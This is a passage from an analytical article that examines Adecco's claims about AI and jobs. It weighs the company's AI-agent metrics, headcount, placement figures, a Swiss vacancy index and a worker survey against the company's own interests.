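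Adecco also sells automation. Its engineering unit, Akkodis, advertises that its AI-Core platform saves clients up to 90% of time and costs on complex tasks. A client that came close to that best case would need far fewer people for those tasks, unless it wanted many more of the tasks done.

### Adecco's own AI agents

In November 2025, Adecco Group set a target for AI agents to "cover" more than half of the revenue of its largest unit by the end of 2026. In March 2026, Adecco Group (2026) announced an agreement with Salesforce for unlimited use of its AI agents through 2027. The price is fixed, according to AWP Alliance News' *Adecco Group posts transcript of Q2 2026 results call* (2026). An extra conversation with an AI agent costs Adecco almost nothing, while an extra call by a recruiter costs wages, so the company has a financial incentive to give the agents as much work as they can do.

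The agents work at seven stages of recruitment. Among other tasks, they screen applicants, help recruiters draw up shortlists and guide new workers through their first days. One agent contacts temporary workers within days of an assignment ending to look for their next one. Corriere del Ticino reported that the agents were in use in 19 countries by November 2026, up from ten a quarter earlier. Adecco was also introducing another Salesforce product, Agentforce Coworker, in more than 40 countries, as Adecco Group (2026) had announced in September.

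Corriere del Ticino also reported that AI now "supported" over 80% of Adecco's revenue, ahead of a target of 70% for the year. Adecco has repeatedly changed its term for this. It said in November 2025 that AI would "cover" revenue and in March 2026 that AI would "power" it, and by August it described revenue as "agent-enabled". Adecco did not define any of these terms in the announcements.

A broad definition would make a high figure easy to reach. Suppose a client pays €8 million a year for 200 warehouse workers. An AI agent does the first interview, asking applicants which shifts they can work, and recruiters do everything else. Adecco could count the whole €8 million as supported by AI, even though most of it is wages.

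Adecco's own figures suggest that the definition is broad. According to Adecco Group's *Adecco surpasses one million AI-powered candidate interactions, cutting time-to-deliver by 50%* (2026), the agents had held 1.2 million conversations with candidates by June, totalling a little over 12 years. That is about 105,000 hours, or five minutes per conversation. About 60 recruiters, each working 1,700 hours a year, could have held all of these conversations in one year, and Adecco has about 27,000 recruiters. The agents also save time on other work, and Adecco has expanded their use since June. But by early August it already described half of the unit's revenue as agent-enabled. The percentage shows how widely Adecco uses AI, but it is a poor measure of how much of the work AI does.

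The 80% figure probably also excludes the group's smaller units, because the earlier targets applied only to the largest one. That unit brings in a little over four fifths of group revenue, so AI would support about two thirds of the group's total.

### Adecco as an employer

In the second quarter of 2026, revenue at Adecco's largest unit grew by 6.6%, excluding acquisitions, currency changes and differences in working days, while the number of staff in sales and recruitment roles stayed flat. Machuel had promised to do more with the same number of people.

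The group's revenue grew by 5.6% while its own staff shrank by 2%, to 33,543. The sharpest reduction was in LHH's professional recruitment business, where fee-earning staff fell by 15% although revenue grew by 1%. AI may have little to do with these reductions. Adecco has been cutting administrative costs since 2022 and restructuring in Germany and France, and LHH's recruitment business had been through a long downturn.

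Adecco managers told analysts in August that AI had made recruiters 25% to 35% more productive, according to AWP Alliance News. If every recruiter in the largest unit had become that much more productive, the unit could have handled its 6.6% growth with about 15% fewer recruiters. Since the number of recruiters didn't change, the gains probably apply only to some recruiters or some tasks so far. Like many of the firms it describes, Adecco uses AI widely, with only a small visible effect on headcount.

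### Investors

Adecco's shares lost 47% of their value over the five years to November 2026, according to Corriere del Ticino. They fell sharply in November 2025, which The Next Web linked to investors' questions about the company's AI plans and dividend. Machuel therefore needs to persuade shareholders as well as the public that AI won't destroy the demand for workers.

Investors responded much better to the results of 12 November 2026. Third-quarter revenue was €6.0 billion, 4% more than a year earlier, and net profit rose by 27% to €113 million. The shares were up 14% that afternoon, after a peak gain of almost 16% reported in trend's *Adecco sieht Lichtblicke auf Markt für Arbeitsvermittlung* (2026).

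The jump does not show that investors agreed with Machuel about AI. Michael Foeth, an analyst at the bank Vontobel, said he was encouraged because permanent placement was growing again, and trend quotes nothing from him about AI. Adecco also announced €75 million in extra annual savings on the same day.

Permanent placement bears on the July claim because Machuel had said that talk about AI was slowing it. An employer who doesn't know whether she will need an analyst in two years may hire a temporary one instead. In the second quarter, temporary staffing revenue rose 5% while permanent placement revenue fell 1%, which fits that explanation. Both grew in the third quarter, according to Adecco Group (2026), so employers may have become a little more willing to make permanent hires.

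Growth in temporary staffing is limited evidence about office work, because much of it in the second quarter came from car making, logistics, and aerospace and defence. Language models can't do physical work such as loading lorries, so Adecco could supply more warehouse workers every year while its clients employed fewer clerks.

### Outplacement as a measure of layoffs

LHH sells outplacement services, so it would be among the first companies to profit if AI were causing a surge of layoffs. Challenger counted about 74,000 announced job cuts that US employers attributed to AI from April to June 2026. In the same quarter, LHH's US revenue from outplacement and related services fell by 1%, and Adecco described a "softer restructuring environment".

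This supports Machuel's claim, and it is more convincing than most of what Adecco publishes about AI because the company would have earned more if the opposite had been true. But it covers only one firm's revenue, and some employers may have hired a competitor or not yet made their cuts.

### Placements in 23 markets

Machuel published figures from Adecco's placements in his November column for Fortune. Across 23 markets, entry-level placements in AI-exposed functions fell by 2.2% over nine months compared with a year earlier, while "demand for highly skilled white-collar profiles" rose by 28%. He wrote that entry-level hiring was under real pressure in exposed office work, particularly in software and customer service.

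"Placements" and "demand" may not be the same thing. If a client asks for ten analysts and Adecco finds four, demand is ten and placements are four. The 28% is also hard to reconcile with Adecco's results. Revenue at LHH's recruitment business for professionals grew by 1% in the second quarter, and so did revenue from supplying technical staff at Akkodis. If Adecco had filled 28% more highly skilled office jobs, these businesses should have grown faster, unless the largest unit filled most of the jobs or there were few of them to begin with. My best guess is that the 28% refers to requests from clients rather than filled jobs, but I can't tell for certain from the column.

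Percentages without totals also can't show whether Adecco placed more office workers overall. If it made 50,000 entry-level placements a year earlier, a 2.2% fall would mean 1,100 fewer. A 28% rise in skilled placements would outweigh that fall if there had been 10,000 of them a year earlier (2,800 more), but not if there had been 3,000 (840 more).

A staffing company's placements can also hold up in a shrinking market if it takes business from competitors. For example, if Adecco had 10% of a market of 100,000 entry-level placements a year, it would make 10,000. If the market then shrank by 5% and Adecco's share grew to 10.3%, it would make 9,785, a fall of 2.2%. Adecco outgrew its main competitors by 1.6 percentage points in the second quarter. If it did equally well in entry-level office jobs, its competitors' placements fell by nearly 4%. Many employers hire graduates without a staffing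 company, so their decisions don't appear in either figure.

To attribute the 2.2% to AI, one would also need to compare it with entry-level placements in less exposed functions, as in the American payroll study.

Taken at face value, the figures fit Machuel's account of uneven change without a collapse. They also fit the possibility that beginners' job prospects are worsening faster than Adecco's clients suggest.

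### The Swiss Job Market Index

Adecco also runs an index of job vacancies in Switzerland with the University of Zurich. It tracks advertised jobs, whether or not Adecco fills them, so a gain in the company's market share can't hide a decline. kmu.admin.ch's *Artificial intelligence begins to weigh on the labor market* (2026), a page on the Swiss government's site for small businesses, gives the results for 2025:

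| Occupations | Change in advertised jobs, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sales, administrative and commercial | −20% |
| Highly qualified IT | −18% |
| Highly qualified business | −10% |
| Senior management | +6% |
| Highly qualified healthcare | +10% |

These figures are less reassuring than the ones in Machuel's column. Advertisements fell steeply for software developers and financial analysts, not only for beginners, whereas the column reports a 28% rise in demand for highly skilled office staff. The two sets of figures can both be accurate, since the index covers one country in 2025 and the column covers 23 markets, mostly in 2026.

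kmu.admin.ch attributes the decline partly to generative AI and partly to the weak economy, and in IT also to cloud services and outsourcing. The differences between occupations suggest that more than a general slump was at work. They can't separate AI from the other causes, though, because an ageing population raises demand for nurses whatever happens to clerks.

A 20% fall in advertisements is also a much smaller change than a 20% fall in jobs. Suppose a company has 1,000 clerks, 100 of them leave each year, and it advertises every vacancy it wants to fill. The next year it places only 80 advertisements. If 100 clerks left again and the company didn't replace 20 of them, it has 980, a fall of 2%. If only 80 left, because people were nervous about changing jobs, it still has 1,000.

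### The survey of 40,500 workers

Adecco's November survey covered 40,500 workers in 36 countries, and three quarters of them said they used AI at work. If so, AI has reached most workplaces in some form without a fall in national employment rates, which mildly supports the July claim. But the figure includes casual use, and a survey of workers would probably leave out people who lost their jobs to AI and haven't found new ones.

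Most of the other questions concern attitudes. Among workers who had helped redesign their own roles, 96% said they were willing to adapt to change, compared with 29% of those whose employers had left them out. The survey can't establish cause and effect, though Adecco Group (2026) suggests it by titling its press release "AI delivers more value when people are involved in work redesign". Managers may invite their most willing staff to take part, and companies that consult their workers may be better run in other ways. The conclusion also recommends a service that Adecco sells.

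### How much the self-interest matters

Adecco's interests are a reason to ask what it left out, such as the OECD's reference to "new signs of weakening", but not to doubt the OECD employment rate, which is the same whoever quotes it. Readers can look for omissions by checking the OECD source and searching for evidence against Adecco's claim.

Nobody outside Adecco can check its finding that 1.4% of laid-off workers said AI had replaced them, or the 2.2% and 28% figures. Adecco must hold thousands of such figures and chose which to publish, so these deserve more suspicion, though less when the result is unwelcome to Adecco, like the fall in entry-level placements. The Swiss index is more trustworthy because a university is involved and Adecco has published bad results from it.

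Machuel's forecast alone is very weak evidence, because he would probably have ruled out a collapse even if one were coming. He might have missed the signs or not wanted to alarm investors. As an invented example, suppose the chance that he would publicly rule out a collapse was 95% if none was coming and 80% if one was. Someone who had put the chance of a collapse at 10% should then lower it to about 8.6% on hearing him. But his interest in the answer isn't evidence that he is wrong. Agreement from competitors such as Randstad or the US company ManpowerGroup would add little, since they too earn most of their money by placing workers.

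Adecco could make its claim more credible by publishing its placements every quarter by occupation, seniority and country, along with the totals and definitions. Economists in many countries have no equivalent of the American payroll data, and they could use these figures to check whether beginners in jobs exposed to AI were falling behind other beginners.
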